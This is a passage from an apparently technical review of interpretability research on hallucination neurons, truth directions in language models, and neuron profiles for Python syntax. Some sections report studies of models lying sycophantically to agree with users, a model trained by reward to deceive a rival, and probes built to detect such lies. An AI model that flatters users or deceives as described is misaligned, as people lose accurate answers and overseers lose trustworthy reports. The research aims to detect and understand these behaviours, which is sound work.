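Cavus and colleagues tested the overlaps against sets drawn at random from all 348,160 neurons. Random sets of 10 and 8 neurons would share about 0.0002 neurons on average (10 × 8 / 348,160), and the chance of their sharing four or more is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. TriviaQA and NQ-Open share only one neuron, but even that overlap would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 draws.

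This comparison underestimates the overlap expected by chance because it treats every neuron as equally likely to be selected, although a neuron that contributes almost nothing to short answers is unlikely to be a candidate for any concept. If only 100 neurons were realistic candidates, the chance of sharing at least four would still be just 0.3%, but the chance of TriviaQA and NQ-Open sharing at least one would be 35%. So the larger overlap is hard to explain by chance, but the smaller one could be a coincidence.

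Even the larger overlap might come from neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact. A researcher could use whether the answer is a person's name as the unrelated concept in the stricter comparison. Repeating the selection with shuffled hallucination labels would give another useful baseline, since it keeps the method's bias toward certain neurons but removes the link between the labels and hallucination.

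Random neurons matter just as much for the causal claim. Cavus and colleagues report that suppressing the selected neurons has a significant effect that random neurons from the same layers do not reproduce. These are the accuracies behind that claim:

| Model and dataset | Untouched | Selected neurons suppressed | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.482 |
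| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.504 |

In Gemma, the random neurons account for 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost, and the remaining point is five questions in 500. In MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, the random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as the selected ones, but in the opposite direction. The significance tests compared the suppressed model with the untouched one, so they don't show that the selected neurons matter more than random ones. A single average for the random neurons also gives little information about how much random sets differ.

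The direction of the effect is also puzzling. If these neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should not make the model less accurate. Accuracy could still fall if the model began refusing questions it had previously answered correctly, but the accuracy figures don't distinguish refusals from false answers.

Other attempts to change the rate of false answers had little measurable effect. When Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to zero, the error rate within a domain rose by 0.19 percentage points, which was not significant. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) steered four models on four medical datasets. Their targeted interventions did not significantly beat the controls in any of the 16 model-dataset combinations, although some tests had fewer than 50 wrong answers.

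Gao and colleagues had instead measured compliance. They multiplied the activations of their selected neurons by a factor between 0 and 3, and found that larger factors generally made models more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give in to a doubtful user and obey harmful instructions. An independent replication on Gemma 3 4B, in the progress report *Week 2* (March 2026), added a control with random neurons. Each unit increase in the factor made the model follow misleading passages 2.09 percentage points more often when applied to the 38 selected neurons, and 0.02 points more often when applied to random sets of the same size. This is much better causal evidence, but only for compliance, and the neurons' effect on false answers remains doubtful.

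### Neurons that can replace one another

The L1 penalty makes overlap hard to interpret when neurons are correlated, because low overlap would be strong evidence of separate mechanisms if each neuron carried information that no other neuron had, but correlated neurons share information. Suppose again that two neurons always behave alike, so a probe can use either, and that the classifier needs a total weight of 4 on them. The L1 penalty is 4λ whether the classifier puts all 4 on one neuron or 2 on each. If one neuron fits the sample slightly better, it tends to get all the weight, and a new sample can easily favor the other.

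An L2 penalty adds up the *squares* of the weights, so it has no such tie. The penalty is 16λ with all the weight on one neuron and 8λ with the weight split evenly, so the classifier spreads the weight over both. This is why Cavus and colleagues compared the two penalties. For each dataset, they took as many top-ranked neurons with L2 as had been selected with L1. These included only 10% of the L1 neurons for TriviaQA, 25% for BioASQ and none for NQ-Open. They also found that 19 of the 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the set.

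To see how much this could lower the overlap, imagine that a model has ten signals related to hallucination, each carried by three interchangeable neurons. The signals are exactly the same in every dataset. For each signal, the classifier picks one of the three neurons at random, and it picks again for the next dataset. It chooses the same neuron twice with probability 1/3, so two sets of ten share about 3.3 neurons. The expected overlap is about

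3.3 / (10 + 10 − 3.3) ≈ 0.2.

More generally, if each signal has m interchangeable neurons, the overlap is about 1/(2m − 1), which gives 0.33 for pairs and 0.11 for groups of five. The observed overlap of 0.286 between TriviaQA and BioASQ is therefore compatible with a completely shared mechanism.

With three datasets, a signal contributes a neuron to the core only if the classifier makes the same choice all three times, which has a probability of 1/9. The probability that none of the ten signals contributes a neuron is (8/9)¹⁰, or 31%. So the core can easily be empty even when nothing about the concept has changed.

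Cancer researchers have seen the same pattern in genes. According to *A robust prognostic signature for hormone-positive node-negative breast cancer*, a list of 17 genes for predicting the outcome of the disease works about as well as established lists, though it shares one gene with one of them and none with another. *Pathway analysis of gene signatures predicting metastasis of node-negative primary breast cancer* compared five published lists and found no gene common to all. Biologists can also check whether genes on different lists belong to the same processes. In *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer*, two lists with only two genes in common shared 142 groups of related genes. Interpretability researchers have no comparable catalogue of which neurons belong together, so they have to work that out from the activations.

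Correlation within one dataset is only preliminary evidence, because two neurons that correlate on trivia questions may not correlate on biomedical ones. A more direct test would keep the neurons selected on TriviaQA, fit new weights for them on BioASQ, and compare their performance with that of the neurons selected on BioASQ. If both sets performed equally well, they would be interchangeable for detecting hallucination, regardless of how many neurons they shared.

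The strength of the penalty also affects which neurons are selected. In the replication described in *Week 2*, making the penalty three times weaker increased the number of selected neurons from 38 to 219 and raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. The neuron that had the largest weight dropped to fifth, and it was not selected when the penalty was strong enough. Cavus and colleagues used the same model, dataset and nominal penalty as the 38-neuron run but got only 9 or 10 neurons, presumably because they labelled and prepared the data differently.

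Vankadaru and colleagues found more signs of redundancy. They ranked the neurons in one layer by how well each predicted wrong answers on its own, first using activations and then using contributions. The probes trained on the two measures differed in AUROC by about 0.005 at most, but the two lists of top 50 neurons had only one to four neurons in common. A random set of 500 neurons did almost as well as the best selection, for example 0.789 against 0.796 in the medical model Meditron-7B.

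That last comparison is less impressive than it looks because the researchers pooled four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron was wrong on 74% of questions in one dataset and 5% in another. Scoring each question by its dataset's error rate, without using the model's activations, would give an AUROC of 0.77. The random neurons may largely have indicated which dataset a question came from. Within the two datasets of medical exam questions, Meditron's probes reached AUROCs of only 0.612 and 0.582.

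The case for redundancy is better in Llama-3.1-8B, where 500 random neurons gave 0.859, compared with the 0.67 that the dataset alone would give. Its probes also transferred well between the two exam datasets, with AUROCs of 0.762 and 0.821. Probes trained on PubMedQA, which has questions about biomedical research, reached only 0.543 to 0.593 on the exams, so even within medicine a probe for wrong answers can depend heavily on the kind of question.

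## Is the shared part a set of neurons or a direction across many of them?

Hallucination classifiers in Gemma 3 4B did better than chance on each other's datasets even when they shared no neurons. The neurons may be interchangeable, or the model may spread a concept across so many neurons that no short list can capture it, and the stable part may be a direction across them.

Suppose the average activation of each of 1,000 neurons is 0.1 standard deviations higher when a concept is present. A single neuron is almost useless as a detector (an AUROC of 0.53). Two researchers each collect 500 examples with the concept and 500 without, rank the neurons by the difference in average activation, and keep the top 50. Because the neurons are equally informative, their ranking depends only on sampling error, which is about 0.06 standard deviations for each difference. The two lists will share two or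 three neurons on average, as random lists would. If each researcher instead uses all 1,000 differences as the weights of a direction, and the neurons' noise is independent, the two directions will have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, and each will reach an AUROC of about 0.97 on the other researcher's data.

Concepts also don't have to line up with the neurons' axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that single axes matched known features of language better after the coordinate system was rotated. One rotation fitted to all 16 sets of features did about as well as a separate rotation for each, and average scores differed by at most 0.015. A concept could therefore lie along one axis of the rotated system and still have no stable list of neurons.

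### The dispute over a truth direction

Researchers disagree about whether truthfulness has one direction. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark reported that probes trained on simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, also worked on other topics. Wording alone does not explain this, because in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) a classifier that used only the words scored 0.50 on a transfer from cities to negated statements about Spanish translations, where the published probes had reached 0.96 and 0.99. But in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi recount that Levinstein and Herrmann found earlier classifiers failing on negated statements, and that Liu and colleagues needed more than 40 training datasets to improve transfer across tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian,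 Kirchhof and colleagues concluded that each task has its own truth direction. They may disagree with Marks and Tegmark partly because they studied whether the model's own answer is correct, while Marks and Tegmark studied whether a statement in the input is true.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, proposed that both sides could be right. On their account, a single model contains some directions that work for every kind of truth, some that work for only one, and others in between. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, with true and false examples of five kinds:

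- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid or invalid chain of implications
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*
- ethical, where the model calls an action wrong or not wrong

They added two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model a multiple-choice science question to find out what it would normally answer. They then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and named an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user. In the honest examples, the user named the model's original answer and the model repeated it.

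For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labelled the *true* ones as lies.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes for the five kinds of truth also transferred well to one another (0.99 from definitional to empirical, for example), but they and existing probes reached only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth. Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains together, including three existing tests of deception. It did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe.

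The 0.28 means the probe detects something related to truth but ranks statements backwards, since reversing its scores would give 0.72. In its training data, true statements were labeled as lies, so if the probe had partly learned to detect literal truth, it would rank ordinary statements backwards.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a more extreme reversal. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to tell an ally the true value of a secret bit (0 or 1) and to tell a rival the opposite. A probe for the bit, trained on conversations with the ally, had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. The true bit and the answer the task calls for are the same in every ally conversation, so the training data could not determine which one the probe would read. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, but it also had about twice as many examples, so the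 gain may not come only from separating the two labels.

The gap between sycophancy and other kinds of truth depends partly on the model's training. Probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B, before its training as a chat assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version with the same probe settings.

### A cosine that takes the data into account

To find out why some probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' directions. Plain cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, but the activations varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions in an 8,192-dimensional space. Two probes can have very different weights along the remaining directions with hardly any effect on their scores.

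They therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on that domain. Two probes that read different neurons with identical activations have a plain cosine of 0 but a Mahalanobis cosine of 1.

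For each pair of domains, the researchers measured the similarity between a probe trained on the first and one trained on the second, using the Mahalanobis cosine, which takes the second domain's covariance into account. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well the first probe transferred to the second domain (R² = 0.98), while plain cosine explained 56%.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores on true and false examples in the new domain, divided by the standard deviation within each group. If the groups are equally large and their scores follow a bell curve, then

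AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new domain's own probe separates the groups almost perfectly, then also

cos_Σ ≈ s / √(4 + s²).

Both curves rise steeply in the middle and flatten at the ends, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line:

AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 cos_Σ.

A probe therefore performs at chance if its scores are uncorrelated with those of the new domain's own probe, and a correlation of 0.5 gives an AUROC of nearly 0.8. By the same formulas, the AUROC of 0.28 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.38.

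The relationship held across three models, several layers and 24 datasets, which also covered gender and general language tasks. R² was above 0.93 in every condition, whereas for plain cosine it fell as low as 0.06. The relationship was weaker (0.79) when the reference direction was a difference of averages. The method also needs labelled examples from the new domain, which can be used to measure the AUROC directly, so it is mainly useful for explaining transfer.

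This weakens one argument for separate truth directions. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reported that directions for correct answers on three tasks never had a cosine above 0.31 in five models, and concluded that they occupy nearly independent subspaces. Azizian and colleagues similarly found cosines mostly below 0.5. Probes with cosines this low can still produce scores that agree closely. But most of Azizian and colleagues' probes also transferred poorly, and that evidence does not depend on the choice of cosine.

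### Removing directions one at a time

A probe trained on one domain may mix a general direction with a specific one. To separate them, Ying and colleagues used stratified nullspace projection, which repeatedly finds a direction and removes it:

1. Train a linear probe on all domains together, and scale its weights to a vector v of length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation: h′ = h − (v·h)v. What remains is perpendicular to v, in what mathematicians call its nullspace.
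3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too. Continue until there are five general directions.
4. Repeat the procedure on smaller groups, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth, to remove what only some domains share.
5. Train probes on each domain separately, using what is left, to get four specific directions per domain.

The first general direction correctly classified between 85% (logical truth) and 100% (insider trading) of examples, and the next four also worked well across the domains. After step 4 removed the shared directions, the single-domain probes mostly remained accurate on their own domain but were near chance on the others. The paper gives the total number of directions removed as 14 in the text and 21 or 22 in the figure captions. In either case, the model contains information about truth in one domain that is of little use in another.

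### Would separate axes give the same result?

The jointly trained probe shows that one direction can fit every domain. It does not show that the model has a general representation of truth. Suppose that ten domains each have their own axis, e₁ to e₁₀, and that truth in one domain has no effect on the other nine axes. The sum

w = e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₀

still scores true statements above false ones in every domain, because the relevant axis supplies the difference and the others add only noise. If each axis separates true from false by 10 standard deviations, the sum separates them by 10/√10, or about 3.2, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. A joint probe could find this sum in a model with ten unrelated representations.

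Ying and colleagues define truth directions by what a probe can read, so the sum of ten axes would count as a general direction. They acknowledge in their discussion that their general directions may be such combinations. The difference matters for an invariant core because a direction that the model itself uses for truth should work on an eleventh domain, while there is no reason to expect the sum to do so.

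Transfer among the five kinds of truth is good evidence against completely separate axes. A probe trained only on definitions would have no information about a separate axis for empirical facts, so it should score near chance on them, but it scored 0.99. Training could also plausibly produce a shared direction. Ravfogel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small networks on data where true statements tend to appear with other true statements. The networks first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which helped them predict what came next.

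Probes for ordinary truth, however, barely work on the two sets of lies, as separate axes would predict. The joint probe also has to rank true statements above false ones in most domains but below them in the expectation-inverted data, which a direction that tracks literal truth in every context cannot do. The joint probe's high scores could mean that the model represents honesty as something distinct from truth, or that the probe adds up separate directions.

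The five general directions rule out the simplest version of the objection, in which each domain has only one axis. In that case, removing the sum of these axes would leave combinations whose weights add up to zero. None of these could have a positive weight on every domain, so the second general direction would have to fail on at least one. But a domain could have several axes. The first general direction could then be the sum of the domains' strongest axes, and the second the sum of their next strongest.

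Ying and colleagues' other erasure experiment used LEACE, a method that changes activations so that no linear probe can predict a chosen label from them. They erased one of the five kinds of truth, retrained the probes on the altered activations, and tested them on every domain. Accuracy fell to chance on the erased domain, but the probes for the other domains still worked on their own domains. Each of those domains therefore has some information not shared with the erased one.

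Transfer between the remaining domains persisted in some cases and collapsed in others. Where it collapsed, the two domains had apparently shared a direction with the erased domain. When the researchers estimated how much each possible group of domains shares, most of the capacity went to groups of three to six, and little went to a direction common to all. This supports partial sharing and makes ten unrelated axes unlikely, but it does not show that the joint probe's direction is more than a sum of partly shared directions.

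A better test would leave one domain out of training, but the general directions came from all the domains together. Azizian and colleagues ran such a test on seven question-answering tasks. Probes trained on six of the tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of the six separate probes also did worse, even with weights fitted to the seventh task. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which mostly shared less than 15% of the coordinates they used, although that comparison has the same weakness as the lists of hallucination neurons.

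They also found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes, and took this as a sign that the separate directions are perpendicular. This argument is less convincing, because if the seven probes were identical, their sum would point the same way as each of them and work just as well.

Tests on new material give more support to a general direction for factual statements. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on statements about cities, Spanish translations and chemical symbols, including cases where the instructions required a false answer. They then gave three models personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and inserted either the true answer or the persona's false one. The probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B and at least 0.900 on every model.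 A sum of separate axes for cities, translations and chemistry would not be expected to detect false claims about the Moon landing, so a general direction for factual truth is quite plausible. The test didn't include sycophancy or ethics.

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, developed a method that could address the objection more directly. It learns a shared direction w₀ together with a correction w_z for each domain z, perpendicular to w₀. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the probability that the concept is present is

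σ(w₀·h + w_z·h + b),

where σ converts a score into a probability. For toxic language, the shared direction alone had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared on statements about five groups of people who were absent from training.

The swap test gives each example the correction for another domain. Suppose two domains have separate axes e₁ and e₂, so the shared direction is just their sum, e₁ + e₂. Adding the first domain's correction, e₁ − e₂, gives 2e₁, which is what that domain needs. Adding the second domain's correction, e₂ − e₁, gives 2e₂, which contains no information about the first domain, so accuracy falls to chance. If the shared direction instead carries the whole concept, the swap should change very little. Karlekar and colleagues confirmed both patterns on partly artificial data where they knew the right answer. Running the same test on Ying and colleagues'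 domains would help show whether their joint probe is a sum of separate domain axes.

### The general direction steers worse

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what a model says. They used the smaller Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as two names. They shifted the output of part of layer 15 along one direction at a time, and measured the change in

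log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

On average, domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05, raising the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07, lowering the ratio by about 7%. On questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, the effect was roughly twice as large for the domain-specific directions and somewhat less than twice as large for the general direction. The domain-specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely, whereas the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

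The sum-of-axes explanation accounts for a weaker benefit, but not for harm. In a sum of ten separate axes, most of the length lies along irrelevant ones, so the push along the relevant axis is only about a third as strong (1/√10). The harm may come from sycophancy, since the direction specific to sycophantic lying reduced the difference even more than the general one did. The test also favoured specific directions, because all its questions were factual and many of those directions came from factual datasets. It doesn't show whether the general direction could make a model more honest in other situations.

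Karlekar and colleagues found a similar advantage for context when they steered refusals of harmful prompts. They divided the likelihood of the original kind of reply by that of the opposite kind, so a ratio below 1 means the intervention has made the opposite kind more likely than the original. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where the harmful prompts differed in style from those in training, the shared direction alone gave a ratio of 2.76. Adding the correction for prompt style lowered it to 0.76. The direction that transfers best is evidently not always the best for changing behaviour.

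### Layer, task and instructions

All of these results come from particular layers and prompts. Poulis and colleagues varied both, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They trained a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 it was almost perfect on the plain statements, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on the negated ones was close to 0. A probe that detects whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way. By the middle layers, a probe trained on the same data worked on both kinds of statement.

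The type of task also matters. Information about simple facts appeared early, while information about arithmetic and counting appeared late. A probe trained on counting how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. The information was present along a direction that the first probe did not use. The model can check two cities one by one without really counting, which may be why the first probe did not work well on five.

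Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the directions. For simple facts, probes trained with and without the question became nearly perpendicular. Plain cosine similarity could exaggerate that difference, but probes trained without the question also lost accuracy at some layers when Poulis and colleagues tested them with it. However, the question helped some probes generalize. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. Researchers who claim that truth has an invariant direction therefore need to specify the layer and the range of prompts, just as those who claim to have found a core of neurons need to specify the datasets.

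### Stable relations between concepts

Even if directions change with context, the relations between concepts might stay the same. For example, "dog" and "wolf" might be close together in a model's activations, with "teapot" far from both. A new context could rotate all three points together. This would change their coordinates on every neuron and the directions between them, but not the distances.

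Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, propose that concepts are stable in this relational sense. They gave 23 language models about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others that drew attention to, for instance, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. For each word w and context τ, they calculated the displacement

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀),

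where r is the word's representation and τ₀ is the neutral sentence. The words did not all move the same way. The most important single direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in their displacements, so one vector per context would miss most of the change.

The pattern of movement was partly the same in different models. Hu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the words. For each one, they used one model to find the other words that moved most like it, then predicted the word's movement in a second model by averaging the second model's displacements for those similar words. These predictions were consistently better than ones made with shuffled similarities, but far from exact.

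This comparison doesn't require matching the two models' neurons, and the models can even have different numbers of dimensions. But it mainly shows that different models respond similarly to the same context, and is weaker evidence that relations within one model survive a change of context, which an invariant core would require. Relations are also harder to use than a direction, because they locate a concept only by comparison with others, whereas a truth probe can score a single statement. Hu and colleagues did not test whether truthfulness has a stable position relative to other concepts.

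## Can controlled inputs separate a concept from what usually comes with it?

Researchers who study truthfulness have to decide which statements and lies count as examples of it, and every dataset adds its own topics and wording. These problems are much smaller for programming constructs, because a parser, the program that works out the structure of source code, can determine whether a snippet contains a for loop. Researchers can also generate thousands of loops with different names, nesting and neighbouring code, and put the word "for" in comments unrelated to loops. A neuron that responds to the loop itself should be active on all the loops and inactive when only the word is present.

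### Subtracting the keyword

Wilam ran this test in *CSP-Atlas*, using a small Python model of the kind that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues introduced in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Most of its weights are zero, which is meant to make it easier to interpret. The test covers 106 concepts: 43 pieces of syntax, such as loops and imports, and 63 builtins, which are names like `print` and `list` that Python provides without an import. It works like this:

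1. Pair each piece of syntax with builtins and generate 50 snippets per pair, 63,800 in all. Vary the names, add unrelated code, and place some snippets inside functions.
2. Record the activations of 2,048 neurons in each of eight layers at the last position, when the model has read the whole snippet.
3. Count a neuron as active for a pair if the size of its activation exceeds a threshold ε in at least C% of the 50 snippets.
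4. Take the intersection over the pairs. For the for loop, this gives the set A of neurons that are active whichever builtin appears with the loop.
5. Generate 50 checker snippets that contain the keyword without the construct, such as `x = 42 # break` or `breakdown_count = 5`. Find the set B of neurons that are active on these, and remove them from A.

The concept fraction, |A \ B| / |A|, is the share of the intersection A that remains after subtracting B. The subtraction applies only to the 58 of 106 concepts with a keyword that can appear alone.

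Pairing 43 pieces of syntax with 63 builtins gives 2,709 possible pairs, but Wilam reports 1,276 and calls this the full set. The snippets therefore cover fewer than half of the possible pairs, and each piece of syntax appears with about 30 builtins on average.

These are the counts in layer 5 at the strictest setting (ε = 0.5, C = 80%):

| Group | Constructs | Neurons in the intersections | Left after subtraction |
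|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements | 6 | 16 | 10 (62.5%) |
| Other syntax with a keyword | 18 | 55 | 32 (58.2%) |
| Builtins | 34 | 36 | 0 |

The simple statements are `import`, `from … import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`. The counts are totals for each group, so a simple statement has fewer than two neurons of its own on average. The high percentages also come from a single layer, and the concept fraction for syntax at this setting is 9.8% when averaged over all eight layers. The syntax fraction was still higher than the fraction for builtins at all nine settings, perhaps because a model can usually identify a builtin from its name alone, as the word `print` nearly always means the function.

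### What an intersection keeps

The neurons most certain to survive an intersection are those that respond to any valid Python, and these are not specific to any construct.

None of the intersections in *CSP-Atlas* was empty. Wilam takes this as evidence of dedicated circuitry, because random sets of the same size would have almost nothing in common. The arithmetic is right about random sets. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues kept about one activation in four nonzero, and if each context activated a random quarter of the 2,048 neurons, fewer than one neuron on average would be shared after only six contexts (2,048 × 0.25⁶ = 0.5). But this baseline picks neurons independently for each context, whereas a real neuron can be active in all of them for reasons unrelated to the construct.

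Language models have neurons like this. *Darkness Visible* (2026) lists seven in one model that are each active on 79% to 91% of tokens. A neuron active on a random 91% of snippets would have about an 88% chance of passing the 80% filter in every one of 30 contexts. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few activations that can be 100,000 times larger than others and stay nearly constant whatever the text, though only at certain positions, such as the first token.

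The counts suggest that the sparse Python model has at least one neuron that is active on nearly all Python. In layer 5, the neurons active on both the constructs and the checker snippets number 6 for the 6 simple statements, 23 for the 18 other pieces of syntax, and 36 for the 34 builtins, or roughly one per construct in every group. One such neuron could account for most of this and would be enough to keep every intersection in the layer from being empty.

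The subtraction removes such a neuron, which makes the 10 of 16 much better evidence than the non-empty intersections. The builtins are a useful control because their checker snippets also put the keyword in strings, comments and names. A neuron that only distinguishes running code from a comment should therefore have survived the subtraction for builtins too, but none did.

However, the subtraction depends on a cutoff. A neuron active on every `break` statement still counts as specific to `break` if it is also active on 78% of the checker snippets, because the filter is set at 80%. The remaining neurons may also represent something broader than one construct. When Wilam grouped the constructs by the neurons left after subtraction, the six simple statements formed a cluster in layer 3, although leaving a loop has little in common with loading a module. He suggests they cluster because each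 is a complete statement with no nested body. If so, some of the neurons that seem specific to `break` represent that shared property instead.

### A difference instead of an intersection

For the calibrated concept profile, Wilam replaced the intersection with a difference between two averages. A neuron that is equally active on everything then cancels out, and there is no need to call neurons on or off. He applied it to OpenCoder-1.5B, the model from the earlier for-loop examples, as follows:

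1. Declare the population. Measure how often different names, levels of nesting and nearby constructs occur in 253,398 Python files, and draw the surroundings of each prompt at those rates.
2. Generate set A, 720 prompts that contain the construct. These consist of eight basic shapes of the construct, each in 90 different surroundings.
3. Generate set B, 720 prompts in which the same keyword appears in a string, a comment or a name, or in another grammatical role. The nearby constructs should be as common as in A.
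4. Generate set C, ordinary code with no particular construct in it.
5. Record each neuron's activation x at the keyword. Rescale it to z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀, where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on set C at the same kind of position.
6. Calculate the neuron's entry in the profile, mean_A(z) − mean_B(z).
7. Draw A and B again with new surroundings and compare the two profiles.

The generator never runs the model. *CSP-Atlas*, by contrast, selected snippets that the model could easily predict, so the model affected which snippets it was tested on.

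Step 5 matters because neurons vary by very different amounts. Suppose two neurons are both 0.5 more active on loops than on the bare keyword. If the first normally varies by 0.1 and the second by 10, their entries are 5 and 0.05, and only the first stands out. The result also depends on what counts as the same kind of position. Wilam used 20 kinds, based on the token's type and how far into the prompt it appears. With coarser groupings, the top-5% sets shared a median of only 73% to 87% of their members with the original sets.

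The two draws agreed closely, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986 over 188 constructs. An untrained network with random weights already gave about 0.71, so some of this agreement comes from the prompts and the architecture. Both draws also used the same eight shapes, out of 1,280 possible for the for loop, so their agreement is weak evidence about loops with other shapes.

Neurons that seem selective for a concept can be much less selective on new examples. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), Wu, Zhao and Chen measured how selective single neurons were for concepts such as cities and people. In one representative model, the gap between a concept and everything else was about six standard deviations on the examples used to choose the neurons, but about two on held-out examples. For several concepts, the held-out gap was smaller than the gap for made-up concepts.

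Wilam also shuffled the labels of the A and B prompts and recalculated the profile. For all 31 constructs he tested, the real profile was at least 7.2 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. Shuffling keeps the model's actual activations, but it only rules out that A and B affect the model in the same way. Any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts would pass this test, even if the difference wasn't the construct.

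### Differences between A and B

OpenCoder processes text from left to right, so its activations at the word "for" can't depend on the loop's variable or body, which come later. The earlier text usually shows whether the word begins a statement or is inside quotation marks, and in Python this is enough to recognise a loop. The profile may therefore represent "for" at the start of a statement rather than anything about repetition.

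This might also explain why constructs with little in common share some neurons. Most B prompts put the keyword in a string, comment or name, so a neuron that responds to executable code would have a high entry for almost every construct. In *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), Wilam reports that three neurons were in the top-5% sets of all 169 constructs whose keyword the model read as the same token in A and B. If the sets were independent, almost certainly no neuron would be in all of them. These three neurons are in the core of every construct, so they can't be specific to any of them.

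The surroundings also differed between A and B despite the attempt to match them. Across eight statements that can contain other statements, such as `for`, `if` and `with`, the largest difference in how often a nearby construct appeared ranged from 19 to 68 percentage points, above the design's limit of 15. Wilam could correct for this in two cases by giving some B prompts more weight.

The correction moved the profile for the `for` loop 2.95 times as far as a fresh draw did, but left the top-5% set about the same. It moved the profile for `with` 5.50 times as far as a fresh draw did, and the corrected top-5% set kept only 77% of the original members, whereas two draws shared at least 92%. The corrected figures are also noisier because they use only a fifth to a third of the prompts.

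An unmatched token can also produce a false finding. Wilam studied how the sets change during training and found that neurons leaving one construct's set seemed to move to constructs that shared a token with it 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. When he excluded pairs where the shared token appeared in only A or only B, the figure fell to between 0.65 and 0.86. He concluded that the pattern came from the prompts, not the model.

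### One word in two roles

Python uses "for" in two constructs. A loop such as `for x in items:` repeats a block of code, while a comprehension such as `[x * 2 for x in items]` builds a list. If the selected neurons respond to the word "for", the two constructs should have nearly the same set of neurons.

The opposite comparison, which keeps the loop but changes the token, is also possible because OpenCoder has separate tokens for "for" with and without a space before it. The token with the space appears in indented loops, and the other appears in loops at the left margin. Their input embeddings are no more alike than those of two random tokens. If the selected neurons respond to the loop, the sets selected for the two tokens should still be much the same.

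The table gives the share of one top-5% set that is also in the other:

| Sets compared | Share in common |
|---|---|
| Two random sets | 0.05 |
| A typical pair of different constructs (median) | 0.13 |
| "For" in a loop and in a comprehension | 0.25–0.27 |
| "If" as a statement and inside an expression | 0.27 |
| The for loop, indented and not indented | 0.49 |
| Two draws of the for loop | 0.87 |

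Wilam concludes that the neurons follow neither the word nor the role completely. The sets of neurons for the same role with two different tokens overlap about twice as much as the sets for the same word in two roles, so the role seems to matter more. But about half of the neurons selected for indented loops are not selected for loops at the left margin. Part of this difference is noise, since each of these sets comes from fewer prompts, and two draws of prompts shared about 84% of their neurons. The code before the loop also differs, because indented loops are inside functions.

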